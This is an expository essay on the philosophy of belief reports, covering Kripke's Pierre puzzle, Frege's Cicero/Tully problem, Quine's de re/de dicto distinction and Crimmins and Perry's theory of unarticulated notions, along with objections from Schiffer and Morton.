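# Belief reports that leave open how the believer thinks of the matter: whether their content is determinate

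## What a belief report says and what it leaves out

A belief report is an utterance of the form "A believes that S", such as "Galileo believes that the earth moves". People use such reports to explain what others have done and to predict what they will do next. A hearer learns from the report which thing the belief is about and what the believer takes to be true of it, but usually not how the believer thinks of that thing. This often doesn't matter, but in some cases the truth of the report seems to depend on how the believer thinks of the thing. Philosophers have argued over these cases since the German logician Gottlob Frege raised the problem in 1892.

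### Pierre's two opinions of London

The most famous case comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), which imagines a Frenchman, Pierre, who speaks only French and has never left France. Pierre has heard about a distant city that he calls "Londres", and because of what he has heard, he says "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, which he and his neighbours rarely leave. His neighbours know no French, so he learns English by talking to them, without translating. He learns to call the city "London" and says "London is not pretty". It never occurs to him that this is the city he heard about in France, and he takes back nothing that he said in French.

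Is it true that Pierre believes that London is pretty?

The content of a belief is the proposition believed, the thing that is true or false and that a sentence expresses. Different people can believe the same proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who would have said "La terra si muove" and who shared his belief with everyone who now says in English that the earth moves. A report also has a content, which is the claim the speaker makes by uttering the whole report. Two people can agree on which proposition Pierre believes while disagreeing about what the speaker claimed. A way of thinking, also called a "mode of presentation" or "guise", is how a believer has an object or property in mind. Pierre has two ways of thinking of London, one from the stories and one from living there.

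Kripke's argument rests on two principles that people use every day without stating them. According to the disquotation principle, a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence, on reflection, believes what the sentence expresses. "Normal" means that the speaker uses the words in the standard way, "on reflection" excludes slips, and "sincerely" excludes lying and acting. The same principle applies to French speakers and French sentences. According to the translation principle, if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, any translation of it into another language also expresses a truth. Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation in French, *Pierre croit que Londres est jolie*, and by translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty. He also assents to "London is not pretty", so by disquotation in English, he believes that London is not pretty.

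Kripke considers each way of reporting what Pierre believes and finds a difficulty with all of them. We cannot disregard what Pierre says in French. Before he moved, he was like any other Frenchman who had heard nice things about London, so he certainly believed then that London is pretty, and he has not changed his mind about anything since. We cannot disregard his English either, because he speaks it just as his neighbours do. Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French and everything he learned in France, leaving him exactly like his neighbours, who surely believe that London is not pretty. A shock that destroys memories cannot give a man a new belief, so Pierre must have had this one already. Disregarding both languages combines the two difficulties. If we accept both reports, we make Pierre contradict himself, although he may be a leading logician. No amount of logic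 would show him his mistake, because he lacks information about a city.

In a variant of the case, Pierre says in French that if New York is pretty, Londres is too, and in English that London is not pretty. On the usual way of reporting beliefs, he believes both premises of a simple argument that New York is not pretty. Yet he cannot draw that conclusion, and he would be reasoning badly if he did.

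A stronger form of disquotation holds that a speaker who is not hiding his opinions will be disposed to assent to a sentence if and only if he believes what it says. Pierre will not assent to "London is pretty", so by this principle he does not believe that London is pretty. But what he says in French shows that he does. In reporting his beliefs, we now contradict ourselves, rather than only attributing contradictory beliefs to Pierre.

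Pierre believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city he calls "London" is not. Kripke grants this but says it doesn't answer whether Pierre believes that *London* is pretty. The descriptions Pierre associates with the two names may not distinguish them either. He might know both as names for the capital of England and the home of Buckingham Palace, if he supposes that "Angleterre" and "England" are two countries, each with its own palace. A believer can therefore think of the same thing in two ways while describing it in matching terms. The problem can also arise within a single language. Kripke's Peter learns of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. They are the same man, but Peter doubts that politicians have musical gifts and takes them for two people. He therefore says both that Paderewski had musical talent and that Paderewski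 had none.

### Frege's puzzle

Frege's older puzzle begins by swapping one name for another, which doesn't happen with English names in Pierre's case. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman orator. Jones knows both names but doesn't know this, and he assents to "Cicero was bald" and to "Tully was not bald". It seems true that Jones believes that Cicero was bald, and false that he believes that Tully was bald. The puzzle is how one report can be true and the other false if Cicero is Tully.

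The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* separates two arguments against allowing "Tully" to replace "Cicero" in a true belief report, both of which rely on disquotation. The first is that the swap would make Jones seem irrational. He would believe both that Tully was bald and that Tully was not bald, which seems unfair to say of someone who merely doesn't know that Cicero is Tully. The second is that Jones refuses to assent to "Tully was bald". By the stronger form of disquotation, he therefore lacks that belief, but by the swap he has it, so a reporter who allows the swap contradicts herself.

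The puzzle arises from three doctrines, each attractive on its own. In *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, Crimmins and Perry (1989) define them roughly as follows.

- Opacity: swapping two names of one thing can change the truth of a belief report.
- Direct reference, also called Millianism after John Stuart Mill: a name contributes only its bearer to the proposition expressed, and no description of the bearer.
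- Semantic innocence: the sentence after "believes that" expresses the same proposition as it does when it stands alone, and this proposition is the content of the belief.

The Jones case is the evidence for opacity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* mostly avoids that word, on the ground that it already favours one theory, and refers instead to apparent failures of substitution. It is safest to use "opacity" for the apparent failures and leave open what explains them. In support of direct reference, Kripke observed that most people who can use the name "Cicero" could say only that he was a famous Roman orator, and would say the same of Tully. Any descriptions they attach to the two names are then identical, but they can still wonder whether Cicero and Tully were one man or two. The behaviour of pronouns is evidence for innocence. In an example from the Stanford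 Encyclopedia, a speaker mentions that Jack and Jill climbed a hill, and adds that "Jack believes that she went up first". The word "she" takes its reference from "Jill", outside the report, and so apparently stands for Jill herself and not for Jack's idea of her. A follower of Frege has ways to resist this last argument, but the plain reading favours innocence.

Direct reference implies that "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was bald" express the same proposition. Innocence implies that they still express it after the words "Jones believes that". So the speaker ascribes to Jones a belief in the same proposition whichever name she uses, and it is hard to see how her report could be true with one name and false with the other, as opacity requires.

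This argument takes for granted that a speaker who reports a belief claims only that the believer stands in a certain relation to a proposition. Without that assumption, the three doctrines are consistent. Crimmins and Perry reject it and hold that the speaker also tacitly refers to particular representations in the believer's mind. Frege gave up innocence. He held that a name inside a belief report stands for a way of thinking of the thing, instead of the thing it usually stands for. Others give up opacity and say the swap seems to matter because of what speakers suggest beyond what they strictly claim.

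Kripke draws a more cautious conclusion than any of these. If the same absurdities arise for Pierre, where nobody has exchanged one English name for another, then it is premature to blame Jones's trouble on the exchange. Translation can even be used to "prove" that such exchanges preserve truth. Hebrew has two names for Germany, "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", and English has one. Suppose we translate a true Hebrew report containing "Ashkenaz" into English, then translate the result back using "Germaniah". By the translation principle, the final report is also true. Readers often take Kripke to be endorsing Millianism with such examples, but Salmón, who is himself a Millian, points out that Kripke defends the view against one objection without adopting it.

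Pierre's case reveals more than Jones's about what a report leaves out. In Jones's case, the change from "Cicero" to "Tully" might explain the whole difference between the reports. In Pierre's, as Crimmins and Perry stress, the sentence "Pierre believes that London is pretty" stays the same, yet it seems that one can use it to say something true when thinking of his life in France and something false when thinking of his life in England.

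### Reports about a thing and reports of a conception

One might hope to explain this by a distinction that the American philosopher W. V. Quine had drawn two decades earlier. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean that Ralph believes there are spies, as most people do. It can also mean that there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy, which would interest the police. With "∃x" for "there is an x such that", Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, wrote the two readings like this:

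Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

Quine called the upper reading notional and the lower one relational. Later writers mostly call them *de dicto* (about what is said) and *de re* (about the thing).

Quine then argued that the lower formula faces a problem. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes he is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach and believes is not a spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy seems to depend on how one picks Ortcutt out, but the formula is supposed to be true of a man however anyone picks him out. Quine's solution was to recognise a separate three-term relation between Ralph, the attribute of being a spy, and Ortcutt himself. In this relational sense, Ralph believes of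 Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not one. Quine denied that this makes Ralph's beliefs contradictory, because it does not follow that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy.

The terms *de re* and *de dicto* have since acquired several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* lists three ways to draw the distinction: by grammar (whether a word outside the "that"-clause governs a pronoun or variable inside it), by substitution (whether names of the same thing can replace each other without changing the truth of the report), and by metaphysics (whether the report directly attributes a property to the thing itself). A report can be *de dicto* in one sense and *de re* in another. "Sally believes that Bill is happy" is *de dicto* by its grammar, yet some defenders of direct reference hold that replacing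 "Bill" with any other name for him would not change the report's truth, which makes it *de re* by substitution. Here, a *de re* report is one in which the speaker claims that someone believes something about an object, without trying to convey how the believer thinks of it. In a *de dicto* report, the speaker tries to convey the believer's own conception.

The reports about Pierre cause no trouble when read *de re*. He believes of London that it is pretty and also believes of London that it is not, much as Ralph has conflicting beliefs about Ortcutt. Kripke set such readings aside from the start and asked whether Pierre believes, *de dicto*, that London is pretty. He sometimes marked the *de dicto* reading with a colon, as in "Pierre believes that: London is pretty."

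Ordinary speakers do not use colons, though, and a hearer cannot tell from the grammar alone whether the believer's way of thinking matters. Suppose that Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." His word "I" reveals nothing about how Alice thinks of him, since she would not think of him as "I". Or suppose that someone ascribes this belief about Smith to many people at once. Each of them may think of Smith in a different way, and the speaker cannot be responsible for conveying all of those ways. Both examples, which come from the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on attitude reports, have the same grammatical form as the sentence about Pierre.

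### Four ways of leaving something open

A speaker who says "Pierre believes that London is pretty" leaves open how Pierre thinks of London. But "leaving open" can mean at least four things, which are easier to tell apart in examples that don't involve belief.

The sentence "The shortest spy might not have been a spy", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, is ambiguous. On one reading it is false, since nobody could be the shortest spy without being a spy. On the other it is true, because the person who is in fact the shortest spy might have taken a different job. English allows both readings, and a speaker normally intends one of them.

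The sentence "It is raining" has a single meaning, but what someone claims by uttering it depends on the context, because the claim concerns a place and no word in the sentence stands for that place. Someone in Paris may use it to say something true about Paris, and then use it on the telephone to say something false about Madrid. Crimmins and Perry use this sentence as their model for belief reports.

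The claim "There is a dog in the garden" is complete even though it doesn't mention a breed, because it is true if a dog of any breed is there. A claim is unspecific in this sense when it has a single, definite content, which is general.

A shopper waves at a shelf of five vases and says "That one is cracked", with no particular vase in mind and without gesturing towards one more than another. "That one" is meant to refer to a single vase, but nothing settles which, so what she said is indeterminate. Had she said "One of those is cracked", her claim would have been merely unspecific, and a crack in any of the five would have made it true.

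It matters which of these fits Pierre. If "believes" is ambiguous, we should ask the speaker which sense she intended. Quine considered this option and distinguished two senses before he turned to the three-term relation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that one should not multiply a word's senses when another explanation is available. If the report depends on context, the same words may be true in a conversation about the trip Pierre used to dream of and false in one about why he complains of his neighbourhood. If the report is unspecific, the speaker claims only that Pierre believes the proposition in some way or other. That claim is true, and so is the report that he believes that London is not pretty. If the report is indeterminate, she might have been making any of several claims, at least one true and at least one false, and nothing makes any one of them the claim she made.

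Kripke would resist putting his puzzle under that last heading. Quine had argued that very different schemes of translation might all fit the evidence, so that "lapin" could be translated as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", with nothing to make either wrong. Kripke says that Quine's difficulty is one of too many right answers, while with Pierre every answer seems wrong. This is a fair description of how the case strikes people, but it does not rule out indeterminacy. If the sentence has one candidate content that is true and another that is false, a flat "yes" and a flat "no" would both sound wrong for the same reason.

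Context dependence can also lead to indeterminacy when the context doesn't settle what is meant. The shopper's "that one" is clear when she points. But someone who knows the whole of Pierre's story might say, with no particular period of his life in mind, that Pierre believes that London is pretty. Has she made one definite claim? If so, what determined it? It could be her choice of words, her intentions, the conversation, or a general rule that doesn't depend on any of these. If nothing determined it, did she say something true, something false, or nothing definite enough to be either?

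## The believer's notion as an unspoken part of the report

According to Crimmins and Perry, someone who says that Pierre believes that London is pretty is talking about Pierre, London, being pretty, and a particular representation of London in Pierre's mind. None of her words stands for that representation. Her report is true if the representation is the one he formed from stories in France, and false if it is the one he formed by living in London. The theory therefore has to explain what these representations are and how a speaker can talk about one without mentioning it.

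Their main example comes from Mark Twain's novel *The Prince and the Pauper*. Edward Tudor, the Prince of Wales, changes places with a poor boy called Tom Canty, and the exchange lasts much longer than the single day they had planned. Edward, now in rags, proclaims that he is the Prince, and an angry mob sets upon him. Miles Hendon, a penniless nobleman, rescues him but takes him for a pauper who has lost his mind. A reader of the novel might explain why Miles does not bow to the boy by saying:

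Miles Hendon did not believe that he was of royal blood.

So that nobody takes Miles for an ignoramus, she might add:

Miles Hendon believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood.

"He" refers to Edward, so given direct reference and semantic innocence, the reader seems to deny and then affirm that Miles believed a single proposition. Some defenders of direct reference conclude that her denial is false and only seems true because of what it suggests. Perry held this view in a 1983 book with Jon Barwise. In *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, Perry and Crimmins hold instead that both reports are true, and that swapping "he" and "Edward Tudor" would make both false.

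### Beliefs and their parts

In ordinary English, "a belief" can mean the proposition someone believes or the believer's own state of mind. Crimmins and Perry use the word only for the state of mind, which they take to be a concrete thing in the head. It belongs to one person, begins when that person forms it, and may later cease to exist. Two people can believe the same proposition, but each does so by having his own belief.

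Crimmins and Perry take notions to be concrete partly because concrete things are well suited to cause reasoning and action. The more important reason here comes from the puzzle cases. Whatever abstract thing philosophers use to classify beliefs, such as a meaning or a description, it seems possible to invent someone who has two beliefs of the same class at once. Kripke's Pierre is an example if the descriptions he attaches to "Londres" and "London" match. Crimmins and Perry recall Kant's point against Leibniz that two drops of water can be exactly alike and still be two drops.

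The parts of a belief are ideas, which represent properties or relations, and notions, which represent individuals. Ideas and notions are concrete particulars, so two people can have similar notions of Edward but cannot share one. A notion is of Edward, rather than some other boy, mainly because of its history. Edward was in front of Miles when Miles formed his notion of the boy in rags, and Miles formed it to keep track of information about him. Much of that information is wrong, but the notion is still of Edward. If another boy had been standing there, the same notion would have been of that boy.

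Some representations stand for different things as the believer's circumstances change. Everyone has an idea of being the person one is now addressing, and the property it stands for depends on who is listening. Miles's idea of being in the past stands for something slightly different at every moment of his life.

If two beliefs share a notion, they are about the same thing from the believer's point of view. A person can also have two notions of one thing without realising it, and his opinions about it can then conflict without his being able to detect this by reflection. If he concludes that both notions are of the same thing, he may link them but keep both in case he is wrong, or he may merge them, as Miles does towards the end of the novel. Crimmins and Perry leave open what notions are made of. They could be words in an inner language, something like file folders, or dispositions of the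 brain to enter certain patterns of activity.

The simplest beliefs consist of one idea together with one or more notions, and the content of such a belief follows from what its parts stand for:

Structure(b) = (Idea, Notion₁, …, Notionₖ)

Content(b, t) = ⟪Of(Idea, t); Of(Notion₁, t), …, Of(Notionₖ, t)⟫

Here b is a belief and t is a time. "Of" gives what an idea or notion stands for at t. The double brackets enclose a proposition, which is true if the objects after the semicolon have the property, or stand in the relation, listed before it.

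The order of the notions in a belief affects its content. King Arthur believes that the knight Yvain smote the knight Kay. His idea of smiting has one place for the smiter and another for the smitten. If his notions of Yvain and Kay swapped places, he would have a belief with the same parts but the content that Kay smote Yvain. Crimmins and Perry call a notion "responsible" for a role in the proposition if it occupies the matching place in the belief. Arthur's notion of Yvain is responsible for the role of smiter, so Yvain has that role in the proposition Arthur believes.

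Miles has two notions of Edward. His prince notion, the older one, dates from when he heard of the Prince's birth. It is associated with ideas of being rich, being named "Edward Tudor" and being unlikely to turn up on an average day, and it guides how Miles reacts to ordinary news of the Prince. His rags notion dates from the attack by the mob. It is associated with ideas of being out of one's mind, looking like a pauper and not being of royal blood, and it guides how he treats the boy. Miles therefore has one belief with the content that Edward is of royal blood and another with the content that Edward is not. Crimmins and Perry hold that a puzzle arises only when someone reports these beliefs.

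### A report about a particular notion

If the reader's claim were only about the content of Miles's beliefs, she would contradict herself, since Miles does have a belief with the content that Edward is of royal blood. Crimmins and Perry propose that she also makes a claim about which notions the belief involves. On their account, this claim is part of the report's content, so it affects whether the report is true, not only whether it is helpful or misleading.

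In the basic kind of report, the utterance and its context supply a particular notion for each object in the proposition. This is notion provision. If u is an utterance of "A believes that S" at time t, its content is:

Con(u) = ∃b [ B(a, b, t) ∧ Content(b, t) = p ∧ Responsible(n₁, r₁, b) ∧ … ∧ Responsible(nₖ, rₖ, b) ]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- Con(u) is the content of the whole report.
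- ∃b means "there is a belief b such that", and ∧ means "and".
- B(a, b, t) means that the belief b belongs to the believer a at time t.
- p is the proposition that the sentence S expresses, just as it would if it stood alone.
- r₁ to rₖ are the roles that objects fill in p, and n₁ to nₖ are the notions that the report is about.
- Responsible(n₁, r₁, b) means that n₁ occupies the place in b that matches the role r₁.

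In Miles's case, p is the proposition that Edward is of royal blood, which has a single role for an object. When the reader explains why Miles does not bow, she is talking about his rags notion, because that is the notion that guides his behaviour towards the boy. She denies the following:

∃b [ B(Miles, b, t) ∧ Content(b, t) = p ∧ Responsible(rags notion, r, b) ]

Miles's old belief about the Prince satisfies the first two conditions but not the third. No belief of his satisfies all three, so her denial is true.

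Now suppose that Miles had been shouting at the boy that Prince Edward was a man of royal blood and would never dress in rags. If the reader then says that Miles believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood, she may be talking about the notion behind his shouting. The formula is the same except that "prince notion" replaces "rags notion", and Miles's old belief satisfies it. The two reports share the proposition p, as direct reference and semantic innocence require, and differ only in the notion they are about.

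The formula requires that some *belief* meet certain conditions, but it does not leave the notion open in the same way. The notion, like Edward, is a particular thing the claim is about. A report of this kind is therefore specific about how Miles thinks of Edward, just as "It is raining", said of Paris, is specific about where it is raining, while "It is raining somewhere" is not.

The formula matches notions with roles because a set of notions supplied by context would not distinguish some reports. Crimmins (1992), in *Context in the Attitudes*, gives the example of "Tom believes that Cicero was louder than Tully" and "Tom believes that Tully was louder than Cicero," which concern the same two notions. Matching notions with names would not be enough either. Suppose Cyril is falling for a trick, and someone says, "Cyril believes that John is John's father." The same name occurs twice, but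 the speaker is first talking about the notion Cyril has from looking at John, and then about the one he has had of John all along.

### How a claim can be about something that no word stands for

Crimmins and Perry call the notion an unarticulated constituent of the report's content. A constituent is a thing the claim is about, and it is unarticulated if no expression in the sentence stands for it, as with the place in "It is raining". In "It is raining here", the word "here" stands for the place, and its meaning helps the hearer identify it. Without that word, the hearer must work out the place from the context.

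Time zones are a closer match for belief reports. A man in Palo Alto is on the telephone to someone in London, and both know that it is morning in California and evening in England. If he says "It's exactly 11 a.m.", he is talking about the time in Palo Alto. If he named an evening hour instead, he would be talking about the time in London. The numeral and the "a.m." do not stand for a time zone, yet changing them changes which time zone the claim is about. Similarly, replacing "he" with "Edward Tudor" in a belief report can change which notion hearers take the speaker to be talking about, even though both expressions stand for the same boy.

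Speakers can also leave something unspoken when they report velocity. A passenger on a train is moving fast relative to the ground and not at all relative to her seat, so any claim about her speed requires something to count as stationary. Speakers specify it only when it isn't obvious, using phrases such as "relative to the ground". English has similar phrases for notions. A speaker may say that Miles believes "in one way" that Edward is a peasant, meaning the way connected with the boy in front of him. Or she may say how Miles would express the belief, what evidence led him to it, or what he is likely to do as a result. On this view, belief reports seem complete only because hearers usually know which notion the speaker means.

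Richard Holton's 2005 MIT lecture notes on the philosophy of language explain the theory through Quine's sentence "Giorgione was so called because of his size." Giorgione and Barbarelli were the same painter, but replacing "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli" makes the sentence false, because "so" then refers to a different name. In Quine's sentence, the name both stands for the painter and gives "so" something to refer to. A name in a belief report may likewise stand for its bearer while also drawing attention to one of the believer's notions, although the report contains no word like "so".

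Mark Richard (1990) instead put the context dependence into the word "believes". He held that the verb expresses different relations in different contexts, depending on which of the believer's representations a given name may represent there. Crimmins raises a difficulty about reports of reports. Tom knows about Pierre's confusion but isn't confused himself, so he has only one representation of London. Someone who says "Tom believes that Pierre believes that London is pretty" may have either of Pierre's notions in mind, and these seem to be two different claims about what Tom believes. Restrictions on how the names represent Tom's representations cannot distinguish the claims, because Tom has only one representation for each name. The difference is easy to explain if Tom's belief is partly about Pierre's notion. Crimmins doesn't consider this a decisive objection to Richard, but it is a reason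 to make notions part of the claim and keep the verb's meaning the same across contexts.

### The blind man and the building

A speaker may try to refer to something that doesn't exist. Crimmins and Perry imagine a blind man facing a distant building. A passer-by who doesn't know that he is blind says, "He believes that that building is far away." She assumes that he can see the building, and she means to refer to the notion he has from seeing it, but he has no such notion. According to the provision formula, that notion was supposed to be a constituent of her claim, so strictly speaking she has made no claim. Yet the natural response, "He doesn't believe that", seems true, which is puzzling if there was no claim to deny.

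The problem also arises outside belief reports. An astronaut on the moon, believing it has time zones, says, "It's three o'clock." A child says, "Santa will come tonight." Neither refers to anything, yet someone can truly reply that it is not three o'clock, since the moon has no time zones, and that Santa will not come.

Crimmins and Perry explain these replies with providing conditions, which are conditions a speaker relies on to pick out what she is talking about. The child relies on there being a generous elf known as Santa, the astronaut on there being a local time zone, and the passer-by on the man's having a perceptual notion of the building. If all goes well, the claim is about the thing that meets the condition, and the condition is not part of the claim. But someone who says "He doesn't believe that" is not assuming that anything meets the condition. In that case, Crimmins and Perry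 argue, the condition becomes part of the claim. The reply then means that none of the man's beliefs both involves a perceptual notion of the building and has the content that the building is far away. The reply is true because he has no such notion.

Strictly speaking, the passer-by has still said nothing. But she was already committed to there being such a notion, and for most purposes we can charitably treat her as having claimed that it exists and figures in the belief. That claim is false, which explains why her report sounds false. Oddly, this explanation implies that the reply "He doesn't believe it" does not negate anything she said, even though it looks like the negation of "He believes it".

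### A report about any notion of a certain kind

In the novel, Miles is not shouting about the Prince when he meets the boy, so the reader can't point to anything he did that would single out his notion of the Prince. She can still be confident that he has one, because every adult of sound mind in England does. They acquired it soon after the Prince was born, and it shows in how they use the words "Prince Edward" and how they behave when the royal procession goes by. Crimmins and Perry call this a normal notion of the Prince, and add that what counts as normal depends on the purposes of the conversation as well as on what is common in the community.

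Perhaps the reader cannot talk directly about a notion she knows only in this general way. If so, she can supply a condition and leave the notion itself unidentified. This is notion constraint:

Con(u) = ∃b [ B(a, b, t) ∧ Content(b, t) = p ∧ ∃n₁ … ∃nₖ ( C₁(n₁) ∧ Responsible(n₁, r₁, b) ∧ … ∧ Cₖ(nₖ) ∧ Responsible(nₖ, rₖ, b) ) ]

The new parts are ∃n₁, which means "there is a notion n₁ such that", and C₁(n₁), which means that n₁ meets the condition C₁ supplied by the context. In the reader's report, the only condition is being a normal notion of Prince Edward. She claims that Miles has a belief with the content that Edward is of royal blood, and that some normal notion of Edward is responsible for Edward's role in it. Miles's prince notion meets the condition, so the report is true. If Miles had two normal notions of the Prince, a belief involving either would make the report true. The claim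 therefore has a definite content even though it doesn't specify which notion is involved.

### Where there is no saying

One can try to tell which formula a report fits by imagining that the notion in question doesn't exist. If the report would then make no claim, it is a case of provision, and if it would be false, it is a case of constraint. This test is hard to apply because people tend to treat a failed attempt at a claim as a false claim, as the example of the blind man shows. Crimmins and Perry officially accept both kinds of report. They also think one could plausibly argue that every successful report is about specific notions, as Crimmins had argued in his dissertation, but they admit that this argument depends precariously on the lack of a clear counterexample.

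They do not think every report must belong clearly to one kind. Suppose the reader assumes that Miles has a normal notion of King Henry, Edward's father, and expects her audience to assume it too. She might be saying that Miles has a belief involving that notion, or only that he has a belief involving some normal notion of the King. The difference matters little to anyone in the conversation, so she has no reason to indicate which she means, and her report can fall between the two. A report that combines provision with constraint is different, because it has one definite content. For example, "Miles believed that he was less noble than Prince Edward", said of the boy in rags, might supply a particular notion for "he" and only a condition for "Prince Edward". The formulas are easily combined to express that content.

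The same uncertainty affects reports about Pierre. Suppose someone says that Pierre believes that London is pretty, once in a conversation about his reaction to the stories he heard in France and again in one about his life in London. If it is clear to everyone in the conversation which of his notions of London is meant, the report is about that notion. If not, the speaker may be claiming only that Pierre has a belief involving some notion relevant to the conversation. Often the circumstances don't clearly fit either description, and then, Crimmins and Perry write, "There just might be no saying."

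They consider this harmless because the report in the conversation about France is true on either analysis, and the report in the conversation about London is false on either analysis. Each report therefore has a determinate truth value even though its content is indeterminate. Similarly, if every vase on the shopper's shelf were cracked, what she said would be true whichever vase she meant by "that one", though nothing would settle which she meant.

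This reply works only if the conversation has already singled out one notion. Crimmins and Perry admit that it can be indeterminate whether a speaker is talking about a certain notion or about any notion of some kind, but only where that notion is the only one of its kind in the circumstances. The speaker discussed earlier knows the whole story and has no particular period of Pierre's life in mind. If her report is about his French notion, it is true. If it is about his London notion, it is false. If it requires only that some notion relevant to the conversation figure in a belief that London is pretty, it is true, because both notions are relevant and the French one figures in such a belief. Since her report is true on some of these readings and false on another, the argument that the indeterminacy is harmless does not extend to it.

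### What the theory gives up

On this theory, particular utterances of "Pierre believes that London is pretty" are true or false, but the sentence itself is not. Crimmins and Perry avoid Kripke's paradox this way, since the principles of disquotation and translation both treat belief sentences themselves as true or false. Pierre's sincere "Londres est jolie" shows that someone could use the belief sentence to report him truly, but not that every utterance of it would be true.

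It follows that belief sentences have no simple logic. Even the inference from "A believes that S" to "A believes that S" can lead from a true utterance to a false one if the conversation has moved from France to London in between. Keeping to a single context makes this inference safe. It does not make it safe to replace the believer's name with another expression for the same person, as they argue from a case of Richard's in which a man watches a woman in a phone booth without realizing that he is speaking to her on the telephone.

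Crimmins and Perry also give up strict compositionality, the principle that a sentence's content comes entirely from the contents of its parts and how they are combined. The usual argument for the principle is that people could not understand endlessly many new sentences without a system. They agree that there must be a system, but see no reason why everything in it should correspond to a word. A report of rain systematically involves a place, and a belief report systematically involves notions. The content of a belief report is therefore no longer a simple relation between a person and a proposition, though some philosophers had required any theory of belief to treat it as one.

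Crimmins and Perry have no general method for working out which claim a given report makes, and they call this perhaps the worst result of their theory. It is also the result that matters most for whether reports have definite contents. They identify what is missing from the words of the report and describe two forms that the complete claim could take. But requiring a notion to be relevant or salient doesn't explain what makes that notion, rather than another, the one the speaker was talking about. They offer instead a study of beliefs, notions and ideas themselves, which they expect to have an orderly logic even if our sentences about them do not.

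### Do speakers need particular notions?

In a well-known objection, the philosopher Stephen Schiffer doubts that people talking about Pierre mean to refer to things inside his head. Crimmins replies that we know at least as much about one another's representations as about one another's left knees. We can refer to a knee even when clothing hides it, and representations interest us far more because we use them to explain what people do. A speaker can identify a notion by what caused it, by the words that go with it or by the actions it leads to. Crimmins and Perry count this as an advantage over Frege's theory, because if a report specified the exact sense in which the believer thinks of a thing, speakers who did not grasp that sense would not know what they were attributing to him.

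The comparison with knees shows that speakers can refer to notions, but not that they regularly do. In *Talk about beliefs*, a review of Crimmins's book of the same name, Adam Morton (1994) describes a case in which the speaker seems unable to refer to one. You tell Morton that you have two secret identities. You might be both Batman and Spider-Man, or both Spider-Man and Superman, and he doesn't know which. You add that Sam believes of you, under one of these identities, that you will save the world. Morton understands you, but he can't identify the notion involved in Sam's belief, and you may not know which it is either. He concludes that in some reports the speaker says only that a suitable notion exists.

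This is a good argument against the view that every report is about specific notions. It has less force against the 1989 theory, because the constraint formula allows for this kind of claim. The condition would be that the notion is of you under one of your secret identities. Morton's broader lesson is harder to answer with the formula. What we know when we report a belief is mostly public. We know which names have come up and who introduced them, and we can connect Sam's belief to the public figure of Batman without knowing anything about how Sam's mind works. A defender could reply that a condition on notions may mention public things, such as a name or a costume. But then the notion seems to add little more than the assumption that Sam has some representation connected to them.

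In another of his examples, the believer has too few notions. Morton has a single notion of noon on Tuesday. He believes from his diary that he should be in his office then to see a student, and from a conversation that morning that he should go sailing with a friend. At ten o'clock he can believe both that he will be in his office at noon and that he will be sailing at noon. Morton thinks we don't have to call this a plain inconsistency, any more than we do in the case of Cicero and Tully. In his view, the natural way to tell the beliefs apart is by the different routes that connect him to the time. Neither formula can separate them, because he has only one notion of that time.

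Crimmins and Perry could insist that the believer has two notions after all, and Morton allows that a theory of the mind might end up supporting this. He denies only that our practice of reporting beliefs requires it. But Crimmins and Perry could also reply in another way. The basic proposal in *The Prince and the Phone Booth* is that a report places some condition on the *belief* beyond its content, and conditions on notions are the version that they develop. Being a belief that he got from his diary would be another such condition. This would handle the example, but they would have to admit that notions are not always what distinguishes one reported belief from another.

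By 1992, Crimmins had replaced his two formulas with one, which resembles the formula for constraint and lets the conditions vary. A condition may be so strict that only one particular representation could meet it, or it may be empty, so that any representation of the object will do. With an empty condition, the speaker says which object the belief is about and nothing about how the believer thinks of it, as in a *de re* report. Crimmins held in his book that such reports are much rarer than people suppose, whereas Reimer (1995) argues in *A Defense of De Re Belief Reports* that they are quite common. The single formula is compatible with either view. But if empty conditions are common, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" will often be true because he has a belief to that effect under some notion. A hearer who takes the report to be false must then have a reason to think that the speaker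 had a stricter condition in mind on that occasion.

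## How wording and setting select a way of thinking

That reason may lie in the speaker's words or in the conversation around them. The cue that philosophers discuss most is a change of name. If a speaker says "Cicero" at one point and "Tully" at another, her hearers will look for an explanation, and the most likely one is that she means two different notions. In *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, Crimmins and Perry treat the change as strong evidence of this, though other facts could override it, because in their view the meaning of a belief sentence does not limit which of the believer's notions a speaker may be talking about. "Tom believes that Cicero is Tully" could in principle be about Tom's "Cicero" notion both times. It would then be true even if Tom had never connected the two names, but it is hard to think of a conversation in which anyone would mean that.

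Names can have a similar effect outside belief reports. The philosopher Jennifer Saul pointed out that "Clark Kent went into the phone booth, and Superman came out" seems true but seems false with "Clark Kent" in both places. Asudeh and Giorgolo (2016), in *Perspectives*, argue that the choice of verb matters too. Someone who knows that Peter Parker is Spider-Man cannot consistently say that Dr Octopus punched one and not the other, but she can say that Mary Jane, who doesn't know this, loves Peter Parker and does not love Spider-Man. On their account, verbs such as "believe" and "love" let a speaker use a name from the subject's perspective instead of her own, and verbs such as "punch" and "kill" do not. They put "murder" with "love", which is doubtful, since if Dr Octopus were guilty of murdering Spider-Man, he would also be guilty of murdering Peter Parker.

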